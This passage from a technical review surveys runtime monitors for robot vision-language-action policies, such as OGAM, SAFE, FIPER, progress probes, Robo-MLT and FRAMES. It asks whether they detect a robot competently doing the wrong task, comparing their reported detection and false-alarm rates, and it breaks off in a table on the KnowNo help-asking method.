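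There is a little evidence that a robot's uncertainty rises when it does the wrong task. Seligmann and colleagues report that their novelty score tended to do better than their consistency score on tasks where the policy fell back on "default" actions that didn't fit the scene, which sounds much like acting on a proxy. But this is a qualitative observation, and the scenes in their out-of-distribution trials often looked different too, with objects in new places or new colours, so the score may have responded to those changes.

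Even if the score did respond to the unusual request, that response would not distinguish wrong-task rollouts from those where the robot correctly fetched the cup, because the request was equally unfamiliar in both. A monitor based on the score might still be useful as a warning before the robot moves.

A probe trained on labelled failures has a better chance of detecting a wrong task, because a smooth motion can be labelled a failure. If the training data contains enough wrong-task executions, and the activations show both what the owner asked for and where the arm is going, the probe could learn to detect a mismatch. With two possible requests and two possible motions, both mismatched combinations are failures and both matched ones are successes, so neither the request nor the motion predicts failure on its own, and a weighted sum of the two can't separate failures from successes. The probe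 needs an intermediate layer that responds to particular combinations, which even *SAFE*'s small networks can in principle represent.

But the training data may not contain all four combinations. If the policy always lifts the bowl, the data contains only successes with "bowl" and failures with "cup". The probe can then fit its labels perfectly by treating every request for the cup as a failure. It would have learned a proxy itself, and it would raise an alarm if the robot ever fetched the cup correctly. To avoid this, the designer would have to include rollouts in which the robot correctly followed an unusual instruction. Even then, the probe might not recognise a mismatch between objects that were absent from its training data.

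If the activations contain no trace of the ignored instruction, labels can't help a probe detect the failure. Suppose 100 rollouts produce identical activations, and 20 are failures because the owner had asked for something else. A probe trained like *SAFE*'s LSTM version does best by giving all 100 a score of 0.2.

How a method uses its labels also matters. *SAFE* labels the whole of a failed rollout as a failure, which is a poor fit for a robot that works well until it drops something. It suits wrong-task execution better, because the robot may be heading for the wrong object almost from the start. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses its second loss to find a change from normal behaviour to failure, and a robot that goes straight to the bowl may have no such change.

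FailureSpot's first stage could make wrong-task behaviour harder to detect. Ma and colleagues' labellers would count a smooth reach for the wrong object as a failure, since their definition includes actions inconsistent with the intended task. But the approximate labels depend only on the actions, so a smooth motion toward the bowl gets the same label whether or not the owner asked for the bowl. If the probe classifies such motions as normal with high confidence, it won't select those rollouts for the human labelling that could correct the mistake.

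### Did the experiments include wrong-task runs?

None of these studies reports a detection rate for wrong-task execution, so the argument that uncertainty misses it remains largely untested. In several of them, the robot could hardly have done the wrong task. According to *SAFE*, FAIL-Detect was tested only on policies trained for a single task. Agia evaluated Sentinel on policies for individual tasks such as closing a box and tucking in a chair. Neither evaluation included cases where the owner names a different task in a familiar scene.

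*SAFE*, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and Ma and colleagues all used LIBERO-10 with its normal instructions, where a policy that ignored the words would usually still do the right thing. *SAFE*'s examples of detected failures are missed grasps, poor insertions, dropped objects and frozen or unstable arms. Its real-robot tasks included putting a ball in a bowl and a knife on a plate, but it did not separate choosing the wrong object from mishandling the right one. Ma and colleagues' labels record only whether the robot was failing at each moment, not how it was failing. The main experiments in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also pool all failures.

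Seligmann and colleagues came closest to testing whether a robot's uncertainty rises when it does the wrong task. In one of their six real-robot tasks, the arm had to open a toy mixer, put in either the yellow or the lilac cup, as instructed, and close it. They used 20 successful rollouts to set each monitor's threshold, which left about 30 successes and 30 failures with π0.5 for testing. FIPER's entropy score caught 77% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. VLA-FAIL caught 33%, Diff-DAgger's perturbation test 30% and STAC 7%.

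The 77% figure is impressive and comes from a task in which the instruction mattered, but Seligmann and colleagues don't say how many failures involved the wrong cup. In 30 of the 80 rollouts, they moved the mixer and cups further than in training, which could have caused both the failures and the spread in the plans. Any wrong-cup runs could all be among the 23% of failures that the entropy missed. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that ignores its instruction while its actions and activations stay consistent.

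Researchers could test this directly with existing equipment. They could run a policy on LIBERO-CF, keep the rollouts in which it competently completed the old task, and compare the monitor's scores on them with its scores in the same scenes under the original instructions. An AUROC near 0.5 would confirm that the monitor can't detect wrong-task execution. If the AUROC were high, they could add the rollouts in which the robot correctly followed the new instruction. High scores there too would suggest that the unusual instruction raised the scores, regardless of which task the robot performed.

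## Can a monitor check that the instruction is driving the action?

A policy's confidence can be high whether or not it used the instruction, so a monitor might do better to check whether the instruction affects the action than to measure confidence. It could track which objects influence the planned action, or change the instruction and check whether the plan changes.

### Tracking attention, object by object

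Darwish and colleagues' monitor, OGAM (Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring), reads the policy's *attention*, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the network's next computation. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier used attention in navigation to detect that a robot is leaving its path, in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*.

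The camera image enters the policy as a grid of patches. Each time the policy computes an action, OGAM weights the attention on each patch by its influence on that action, then scales the results to add up to 1. Let aₚ be the result for patch p, and let c_{p,o} be the fraction of the patch that object o covers. The object's *attention share* is

s_o = Σₚ aₚ · c_{p,o}

A patch with 10% of the attention, half covered by the cup, adds 5 percentage points to the cup's share.

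Darwish and colleagues group the shares by role so that they can compare tasks with different objects. The groups are the objects named in the instruction, the unnamed object with the largest share, all other unnamed objects, and the gripper. OGAM takes the square root of each group's share so that one large share doesn't dominate. If the owner asks for the cup and the policy plans a reach for the bowl, the cup's number should be low and the bowl's should be high.

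OGAM then compares these four numbers with those from a recorded success. A language model reduces the request to a form such as move(wine, wine-rack) and rejects requests that seem unsafe or impossible. The monitor then retrieves the recorded success that has the same type of action and shares the most objects with the request.

A second-by-second comparison would penalise a robot for being slow. *Dynamic time warping* avoids this by matching one moment in a run with several consecutive moments in the other, as long as the order stays the same. The cost c(i, j) of matching moment i of the new run with moment j of the reference is the sum of the absolute differences between their four numbers. The cheapest total cost up to that pair is

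D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

The *on-track* score is the lowest cost of matching the run so far with any opening part of the reference. The *completion* score is the lowest cost of matching any opening part of the run with the whole reference. Both scores divide D(i, j) by i + j.

Suppose there are only two roles, the named object and its strongest competitor, and the reference goes from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1). Three new runs that all start at (0.3, 0.3) would have these scores after three moments:

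| New run | On-track | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at (0.3, 0.3) for a moment, then moves to (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Moves to (0.1, 0.9) and stays there | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The stalled run is still on track, because waiting isn't penalized, but it hasn't completed the reference. The run that turns to the competitor scores badly on both staying on track and completing the reference.

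OGAM subtracts the average for successful runs of the same task at the same moment from each score. It stops the robot if either difference stays above its threshold for 3 seconds. It ignores the first 2 seconds, when attention is still settling, so the earliest possible stop is at 5 seconds.

### Which failures did OGAM stop?

Darwish and colleagues tested OGAM in simulation on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, rewording each instruction in 13 ways without changing its meaning. This gave 130 rollouts for each of four policies, and all the detection rates come from these rollouts.

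| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

All four policies had succeeded with the original wording, and nothing else changed, so the new wording caused every failure. At least some of these failures involved the wrong object. In one OpenVLA rollout, the policy stopped attending to the bowl and drawer and attended mainly to the plate. OGAM's stop at 5 seconds would have prevented 15 seconds of handling the wrong object. With π0.5, at least half of the stops came at the earliest possible moment, which suggests those rollouts went wrong almost from the start.

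The results don't separate wrong-object failures from physical ones. But most of the 12 failures that OGAM didn't detect were the physical misses mentioned earlier. This suggests that OGAM missed few wrong-object failures, which is encouraging for catching proxies.

The samples are small. A monitor that stopped only 76% of π0.5's failures in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 11. Darwish and colleagues computed the stops from recordings, so OGAM never interrupted a robot. The 5% false-stop target is not guaranteed. A version calibrated on separate successful runs, which does bound the false-stop rate if the runs are exchangeable, stopped 76% to 100% of failures, depending on the policy.

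Attention may not account for most of the monitor's performance. When Darwish and colleagues applied the same time-warping rule to the robot's actions, with no attention data, it still stopped 72% to 100% of failures. Monitoring the attention share of the named objects without a reference run stopped only 40% to 82%. Every rollout of a task started from the same state with the objects in the same places, so the recorded success nearly specified the correct motions. Attention shares might transfer better than recorded motions to a kitchen where objects move, but we can't tell from these tests.

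The experiment that came closest to testing for wrong-task execution used a separate set of 87 generated instructions, which combined familiar actions and objects in new ways. A language model classified 24 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and a human reviewer agreed with 74 of the 87 classifications. None of the four policies completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training in 17 of its 24 rollouts on those instructions.

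OGAM's detection rates don't include these rollouts. Darwish and colleagues had no successful runs of the new instructions to use as references, and report only that OGAM rejected every rollout. Since no rollout succeeded, a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar instruction would have had the same result, so this can't show whether OGAM would have let a correct rollout continue.

Attention was related to where OpenVLA went. The model's median early attention share for the most relevant named object was 0.26 in the 23 rollouts where the robot engaged with that object and 0.06 in the others. Attention share distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79.

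OGAM's need for a successful run as a reference is a serious limitation. If the policy has never fetched the cup in this kitchen, no recorded success exactly matches the owner's request for it. The role groups allow comparison with a success that involved other objects, but they discard information. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl" name the same two objects, so OGAM may not distinguish a robot doing one from a robot doing the other. It would also pass a robot that lifts the requested bowl out of habit, because the attention would probably match a successful run.

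### Features with names

Attention weights are only one of the internal signals a monitor can read. A policy's activations contain much more, but each number in them mixes several quantities. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate these quantities with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network rebuilds each activation vector x from a large set of learned directions, called features, while using as few of them as possible. Its training minimises

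‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, αᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and λ is the penalty for using features.

Ahmed and colleagues name a feature after a recorded fact, such as "the gripper closes next", if that fact is true nearly every time the feature is active. They check each name on new rollouts. Their monitor, MIND, tracks how long each named feature stays active and how often it switches on or off. It combines these numbers in a weighted sum, with weights learned from labelled successes and failures. The sum shows which features contributed most to an alarm. For example, if the "closes next" feature is active before the "gripper near the bowl" feature, the policy is closing the gripper too early.

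With π0.5 in simulation, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor that used the full activations. On a real arm, its AUROC was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and both intervals included chance level. The operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so the monitor had little data from each failure. The written explanations named the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

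None of these figures measures how well a monitor detects a robot carrying out the wrong task. The simulated tests used the tasks that come with LIBERO and another benchmark, and many of π0.5's failures occurred because Ahmed and colleagues had moved or rotated objects. MIND's features describe the gripper, the stage of the task and the next movement, but not whether the arm is approaching the object named in the instruction.

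A designer could look for features that predict the arm's destination and compare that destination with the request. But increasing a feature that predicts a movement may not make that movement more likely. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that was active when the arm was about to move in the +x direction. When they forced it to a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%.

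### Taking the instruction away

A more direct test is to change the instruction and compute the action again. Counterfactual action guidance already does this, steering the arm by the difference between the plan with the instruction, a(v, ℓ), and the plan without it, a(v). Fang and colleagues don't test that difference as an alarm, so its use in a monitor is an inference. One possible score is

s = 1 − ‖a(v, ℓ) − a(v)‖ / (‖a(v, ℓ)‖ + ‖a(v)‖)

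which is 1 if removing the instruction leaves the plan unchanged. If the gripper would move 10 cm left with the instruction and 10 cm forward without it, s is about 0.29. The monitor would raise an alarm when s is high. It would need only the ability to query the policy a second time, with no access to its activations. For a policy such as π0.5, both plans should start from the same random noise, since otherwise they would differ even if the words had no effect.

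This check would interrupt many successful rollouts, because a policy that always lifts the bowl should have the same plan whether or not the owner asks for the bowl. OpenVLA-OFT did LIBERO's object tasks almost as well with no instruction, so s would probably be high in nearly all of those rollouts. A high score can therefore show that the policy is relying on the scene, but not that it is doing the wrong task. A designer could limit the alarm to requests that differ from the scene's usual task, such as the owner's request for the cup.

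A low score can also be misleading, because a blank instruction is unfamiliar to the policy. π0 did badly on LIBERO without instructions, so its plans must often have changed, yet it still completed the old task in nearly half of its LIBERO-CF rollouts. The check might well have passed many of those. Fang and colleagues also used a separate policy without language, which would give a cleaner baseline, but two separately trained policies can disagree for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Comparing the same policy's plans for "pick up the cup" and "pick up the bowl" would avoid both problems.

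As with uncertainty, the most useful comparison comes before the arm has committed to an object.

### Measuring how much the words matter overall

The same idea can describe a policy as a whole. Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, define *language ignorance* using the mutual information between instruction and action, averaged over a task:

Λ = 1 − I(ℓ; a | v) / log |L|

Here v includes the robot's readings of its own body, and |L| is the number of possible instructions. A score of 1 means the instruction doesn't influence the action, and 0 means the action reveals exactly which instruction the owner gave.

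With two equally likely requests, the denominator is 1 bit. In the earlier comparison of uncertainty and information, one policy always favoured the bowl, and its Λ is 1. The policy that picks the requested object 98% of the time has a Λ of about 0.14, but so does the policy that reliably swaps the two objects.

Darabi and Trivedi report the following scores in simulation for OpenVLA and for their own system, ProGAL-VLA.

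| Type of instruction | OpenVLA | ProGAL-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Spatial | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Relational | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Estimating Λ takes many instructions, so it is better suited to choosing a policy before deployment than to stopping a particular rollout. ProGAL-VLA does, however, have its own runtime signal. A planner turns the request into a short goal such as grasp_green_mug, and an attention step matches that goal to a list of objects with their 3D positions. The action policy receives the result in place of the words. If αᵢ is the attention on object i, the entropy

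H = −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ

is high when several objects match about equally well, and the robot can then ask for clarification. In a test where half of the instructions were ambiguous, such as "pick up the block" with several blocks present, ProGAL-VLA had an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting the ambiguity, compared with 0.52 for OpenVLA.

An entropy alarm would miss cases where the robot matches the instruction to the right object but acts on another. If there is only one cup, "pick up the cup" isn't ambiguous, so the attention would settle on the cup and the entropy would be low, but the arm could still go to the bowl. The action policy also receives the camera images, so it could learn to ignore the matched object just as other policies ignore the words. ProGAL-VLA's low Λ suggests that this was uncommon in simulation.

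### When the words lead to the wrong place

The hardest case for all these checks is a policy that responds to the word "soup" by reaching for where the soup used to be. The with-and-without difference would still be large, as it was for guidance, and Λ could be low, because each instruction sends the arm to a different familiar place.

Attention may be no better. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct route from words to action, its reaches to moved objects more than doubled, but the attention from its action computation to those objects hardly changed. Similar attention can therefore accompany quite different behaviour. OGAM might still detect more attention to whatever now occupies an object's old position, and its weighting of attention by influence on the action might help. But Darwish and colleagues kept every object in its original position, so their results don't cover this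 case. They also acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention explains a network's output.

Zhang and colleagues found a way to separate the direct route from the one through the image while the robot runs. π0.5 makes a plan by starting with random noise and repeatedly applying a predicted correction v. They compute v again with each route blocked in turn, which gives two effects:

v_g = v − v(image route blocked)

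v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

The *Pathway-Separated Guidance* method replaces v with v + a · v_g − v_d, where a sets how much to amplify the image route. On LIBERO's object tasks, when the target was moved, this raised the share of rollouts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

The two effects could also provide an alarm, although Zhang and colleagues use them only for guidance. Suppose the image route shifts the plan 3 cm right, toward the soup, while the direct route shifts it 8 cm left, toward the soup's old place. If the effects add, the instruction shifts the plan 5 cm left overall. Measuring only the size of that shift would not raise an alarm, but comparing the directions of the two effects would. In familiar scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so a correct rollout driven by habit should not trigger this alarm. If the policy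 ignores the words entirely, both effects will be close to zero, so the monitor would also need the simpler with-and-without check.

This alarm can work only if the policy still uses the image to locate the named object. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average, while in π0 it stayed near the average. π0 never reached for the moved object when either route was blocked. The difference between the two policies existed before their training on LIBERO, so a designer could test for it when choosing a base model. A policy like π0 may have no correct internal signal that conflicts with the wrong motion, in which case the monitor would need an outside model to locate the soup.

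## Can a monitor follow a long instruction step by step?

Suppose the owner gives the robot ten steps for clearing the kitchen table. The second is to put the cup in the sink, but the robot puts the bowl there instead. A judge that watches the finished recording can report this only after eight more steps, some of which may have depended on the cup. It may miss other mistakes, such as two steps done in the wrong order, if the table ends up looking right. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that a monitor should look for early deviations instead of classifying the result afterwards, because failures in long tasks emerge gradually.

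A step monitor has to divide the instruction into steps, recognise when each one is complete, and notice if the robot skips, repeats or reorders them. The current camera image may not be enough for this. *Robo-MLT* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tests blood samples. It has to push a tube into an analyser before the test and pull it out afterwards. The tube at the inlet looks much the same both times, so the right action depends on what the robot has already done.

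### Progress toward the right place

*Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early learned progress monitor for an agent trained to follow written directions through photographed houses. At each step, the agent weights the words of the directions by how much they matter for the next move. The monitor combines these weights with the images and the agent's memory to estimate how much of the route is complete.

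The training target is based on the distance to the goal. If the agent starts d₀ metres away and is now dₜ metres away, the target is

yₜ = 1 − dₜ/d₀

The target for the progress estimate is 0 at the start and approaches 1 near the goal. If the goal is initially 10 metres away, the target is 0.6 when the agent is 4 metres from it and −0.2 when the agent is 12 metres from it. When the estimate falls after a move, the agent steps back and tries the next most probable direction. In unfamiliar houses, a version that searched through several candidate routes reached the goal in 57% of attempts, compared with 50% for the best earlier system. Part of this gain came from a new way of matching words with images.

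This target measures progress toward the requested place. An agent that walks without hesitating to the wrong room gets a low target value, so the monitor has to learn to distinguish progress toward the requested place from movement toward another. Tasks for robot arms rarely have a comparable distance to measure, because no single point in a kitchen represents a cleared table. Several newer monitors therefore use time instead.

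### Progress as time remaining

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their monitor a *progress probe*. They take successful demonstrations and label each moment t with the fraction of time remaining, ζₜ = 1 − t/T, where T is the length of that demonstration. They then run the demonstrations through π0.5, record the activations z at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of them to the labels:

ζ̂ₜ = w · zₜ + b

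The method needs no recorded failures, and nobody has to label the demonstrations by hand. If successful demonstrations last μ seconds on average, a robot on the normal schedule has 1 − t/μ of its time remaining at moment t. The monitor's score is the gap between the probe's reading and this schedule:

sₜ = ζ̂ₜ − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose the task normally takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, the scheduled value is 0.5. If the probe reads 0.8, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.3. If the probe reads 0.3, the robot is ahead and the score is −0.2, which can't raise an alarm because the monitor raises alarms only when the robot is behind.

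Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe with other monitors on 600 simulated rollouts of six tasks. Half of the rollouts failed. One of the other monitors was a vision-language model from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), trained to estimate progress from video. The table gives two kinds of AUROC. Episode-level AUROC measures how well the highest score in each rollout separates failed rollouts from successful ones. State-level AUROC measures how well the score at each moment separates moments after a failure began from all others. For the unseen tasks, each monitor was trained on three tasks and tested on the other three.

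| Monitor | Episode, all tasks | State, all tasks | Episode, unseen tasks | State, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| FIPER, image novelty | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| FIPER, entropy of plans | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.779 | 0.666 | not tested | not tested |
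| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | not tested | not tested |

At the episode level, the probe nearly matches SAFE and the fine-tuned Robometer, both of which also trained on 300 failures. It is weaker at the state level, so it is better at detecting whether a rollout fails than when. With a threshold allowing 5% false alarms, it caught 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end, while SAFE's LSTM version caught 37% and 72%. The probe is much faster than Robometer, taking 0.026 milliseconds per reading compared with about 550.

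The methods are harder to rank on a real robot. Over six tasks on a Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average state-level AUROC of 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer and 0.69 for the novelty score logpZO. But a plain mean of the six task figures puts logpZO ahead of the probe, at 0.76 to 0.72. The reported averages may differ because they pool moments from all the tasks. On pouring coffee beans, the probe's AUROC was 0.26, far worse than chance, though each task had only 20 rollouts.

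Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report results for wrong-task execution, so we can only infer from the method how the probe would respond if the robot lifted the bowl instead of the cup. If lifting the bowl takes as long as lifting the cup and passes through similar stages, the probe could read 0.5 after 10 seconds, right on schedule. The activations contain traces of the instruction, so the probe might detect the mismatch. But every demonstration it trained on made progress toward the instructed task, so it had no examples of progress on the wrong task to learn from.

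The probe might eventually raise an alarm, because the schedule keeps falling after the normal finishing time. If the robot lifts the bowl in 20 seconds and then waits, with the probe reading 0, the score passes a threshold of 0.2 at 24 seconds, four seconds after the lift. The same effect may inflate the episode-level AUROC if failed rollouts run to the time limit, as they do on LIBERO. An alarm based only on elapsed time would then detect many failures, and the comparison doesn't include one.

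### Progress measured against the words

Robometer's training includes examples of a robot doing the wrong task. Given an instruction, the model estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability of success for each frame of a video. For an ordinary successful demonstration, the progress target again rises steadily with time to 1. Liang and colleagues also pair videos with instructions for different tasks and set the progress target to 0 throughout. A smooth lift of the bowl should then count as no progress toward "pick up the cup".

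The researchers had each model score successful videos from new scenes against the videos' own instructions and those of other tasks. Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the other models did. The researchers also used it to detect failures on seven manipulation tasks and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 1. Robometer averaged 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, a similar model, and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

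These results are promising for catching proxies, but they probably overstate how well Robometer would do in the owner's kitchen. Its mismatched instructions come from across a collection of more than a million trajectories, so, as with CoVer, the model can reject many of them because the scene is wrong, without checking which object the robot took. It has to tell the cup from the bowl only when the collection has demonstrations of both in similar scenes.

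Sentinel, the system in Agia's thesis, uses a general vision-language model without further training. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons in writing and then labels the rollout as acceptable or failing. The time limit helps it distinguish a slow robot from one that won't finish.

In a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o needed video to tell failures from successes. It flagged every rollout as a failure when it saw only a single image, but with video it caught 77% of failures and flagged 9% of successes. On a real robot that had to push a chair under a table, it caught nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms in ten successes. In simulated tests where most failures were a lack of progress, Sentinel's consistency monitor, STAC, caught 44% of failures alone and 93% together with the vision-language model.

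Agia counts confidently putting an object in the wrong place as a failure of progress, so this check is meant to cover a robot doing the wrong task. The model is also given the owner's request. But the tests don't show whether it would catch the mistake with the bowl, because each policy had learned only one task. In the box-closing task, the check took about 21 seconds on average to detect erratic failures. Agia relies on STAC to catch those quickly and argues that failures of progress don't need immediate intervention. A delay may be acceptable when an arm has stalled, but it is dangerous when a robot has switched on the stove by mistake.

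### Keeping a place in the list

A single progress number doesn't show which step the robot is on. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to name the current phase, such as "pick", "transport" or "place", and to estimate the probabilities of failure and completion. The model uses the instruction and the last eight sets of camera images. Since few robot recordings have such labels, it first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled recordings and then from only 52 or 100 labelled ones.

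With 100 labelled recordings, the model identified the phase correctly 93.6% of the time. Its estimates also have to be stable, because a momentary switch from "pick" to "transport" could lead the robot's planning software to start the next step too early. Ajith and colleagues therefore supervised the model at every moment of each clip during training and penalised it when its estimates for neighbouring moments disagreed. In a similar model, these changes reduced the rate of false switches from 15.2% to 5.0%.

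RoboMonitor also triggered recoveries while the robot worked. It detected 11 of 12 failures in 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, and 15 of 18 in 40 real trials of packing reels into a box. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries. The robot recovered from 24 of the 26 detected failures and completed 39 of the simulated trials and 35 of the real ones.

RoboMonitor's phase labels don't name the object, so a robot that picks up the wrong one is still in the "pick" phase. The failure estimate could in principle detect the mismatch, because the model receives the instruction. The results don't show whether it does, since Ajith and colleagues don't separate wrong objects from missed grasps and drops. The model also assigns one phase to the whole robot, so it can't track two arms doing different steps at once.

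Robo-MLT uses a vision-language model to turn the laboratory protocol and a view of the bench into an explicit, ordered list of steps. One blood sample takes seven steps, from grasping the tube to discarding it. A pointer marks the current step. Every 0.75 seconds, a small network uses the six most recent sets of images and the text of that step to estimate the probability that the step is complete and the probability that the robot can no longer complete it. The pointer advances when the completion probability is at least 0.6 twice in a row. The system makes a new plan when the other probability is at least 0.8 three times in a row, or if a step lasts more than 30 seconds.

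The pointer distinguishes inserting the tube from withdrawing it, even when the images look the same. Zeng and colleagues replayed 50 recorded blood-testing workflows and checked whether the monitor advanced at the right moments.

| Monitor | Workflows with every step on time | Steps on time | Early | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-MLT, six sets of images | 48 of 50 | 333 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
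| Robo-MLT, one set of images | 18 of 50 | 172 | 148 | 12 | 3 |
| General vision-language model | 10 of 50 | 96 | 220 | 14 | 5 |

The general model, Qwen3.7-Max, had no training on these tasks and mostly moved on too early. This is serious because the policy then gets the instruction to start the next step before it has finished the current one.

On the real robot, Robo-MLT processed every blood sample correctly in 82% of trials. π0.5 did so in 52%, although it had trained on the same step boundaries. When an operator took the tube from the gripper, Robo-MLT completed the remaining work in 18 of 20 trials. When the 30-second limit was the only way to detect the problem, it completed the work in 13.

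The pointer shows which step the robot should be doing, but the arm may be doing something else. If it grasps the neighbouring tube, the network might well report that "grasp the tube" is complete. This is an inference from the training data. All the examples of completion came from correctly performed steps, and the examples of steps the robot could no longer complete came from samples an operator had removed or mishandled. None of these examples required the network to reject a competent grasp of the wrong tube.

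### Writing down what each step should achieve

A more direct way to catch the wrong object is to state in advance what counts as success or failure. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for a humanoid robot, in which a language model chooses each step and writes three conditions for it: what must be true before the step, what should be true afterwards, and what would show that it has failed. For "put the cup in the sink", the success condition might be that the cup is in the sink and the gripper is empty, while a failure condition might be that the robot has lifted another object.

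About once a second, a vision-language model compares three camera views from before the step with three current ones. It also gets a summary of how far objects have moved and which contacts have changed, then labels the step as in progress, successful or failed. A "failed" label stops the robot, while a "successful" label counts only after the motion has ended.

Periasami and colleagues tested this monitor on 100 simulated trials in which a person controlled the robot. It detected 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes. In two of the five tasks, the failures resemble wrong-task execution. One task was to lift a red box that stood near a blue box of the same shape. The other was to put the red box on a blue pad rather than a yellow one. The monitor caught all ten lifts of the wrong box and all ten wrong placements, with one false alarm in 20 correct trials. It had to recognise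 the boxes from the images, because it didn't receive their names or positions.

This is the most direct evidence that a step monitor can detect when a robot moves competently toward the wrong goal. But a monitor that catches only 86% of such cases in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Red and blue boxes are also easier to tell apart than most objects in a kitchen drawer, and the simulator supplied the contact information. Periasami and colleagues had not yet tested the monitor together with the planner and the recovery system.

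Written conditions should also help the monitor check the order of steps, though the trials didn't test this. If "rinse the cup" requires the cup to be in the sink, a robot that skipped the previous step will fail the check before it turns on the tap. But if the planner misreads the request and writes "the bowl is in the sink", the monitor will approve the wrong action. The list also needs a final condition that the robot does nothing more, or the monitor will miss a robot that puts the apple on the tray as asked and then adds the banana.

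### False alarms accumulate over steps

Checking every step gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. Suppose it has a 5% false-alarm rate at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm during a perfect rollout is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

At FRAMES's rate of 4 false alarms in 50 successes, the figure would be 57%. This projection is rough because three of the four false alarms came from a single task, in which the robot's hands passed close to a box without touching it.

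Errors at different steps are often not independent. The general vision-language model that Zeng and colleagues tested was on time at only 29% of step boundaries. Workflows averaged just under seven boundaries, so if errors were independent, only about 1 in 4,000 workflows would be flawless. The model made no mistakes in 10 of the 50 workflows, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the others. If false alarms cluster in the same way, they will interrupt fewer rollouts. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of ten steps, the share of good rollouts with a false alarm can range from 5%, if the alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do.

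The designer doesn't need to know how errors at different steps depend on each other if they calibrate the monitor on whole rollouts. They can do this with the max-conformal method or, if some steps normally score higher than others, with functional conformal bands. Both methods rank each past successful rollout as a single case, so the 5% limit covers all ten steps together.

Lowering the false-alarm rate means the monitor will miss more failures. If a task has ten steps that are independent and equally prone to false alarms, a 5% limit on the whole rollout allows only about 0.5% per step, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single step. Complete successes are also harder to collect for long tasks. A policy that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, independently, finishes all ten in only about 60% of rollouts.

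This calibration requires a graded score. FRAMES returns a verdict with no threshold to raise, so its designers would have to ask the model for a probability or wait for several failure verdicts in a row. Robo-MLT already waits for consecutive readings, but each reading shares five of its six sets of images with the one before. A misleading view of the tube can affect several of these readings, so waiting for the third gives less protection than three independent checks would.

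## When should the robot ask a person, and does asking catch a proxy?

A monitor that detects trouble can stop the robot, but it often can't determine what the owner wanted. The robot can ask the owner, but each question is an interruption, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential rule with a system called KnowNo. The system is designed for robots in which a language model plans the next step in words and a separate low-level controller, such as a policy, turns that step into motion.

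### Two bowls and a microwave

Suppose the owner says "place the bowl in the microwave" while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl stand on the counter. KnowNo gives the language model a text description of the scene, and the model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here", then asks the model which letter is right and reads the probability it assigns to each letter. KnowNo compares letters instead of full sentences because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. The probabilities below are invented.

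| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.32 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.06 |
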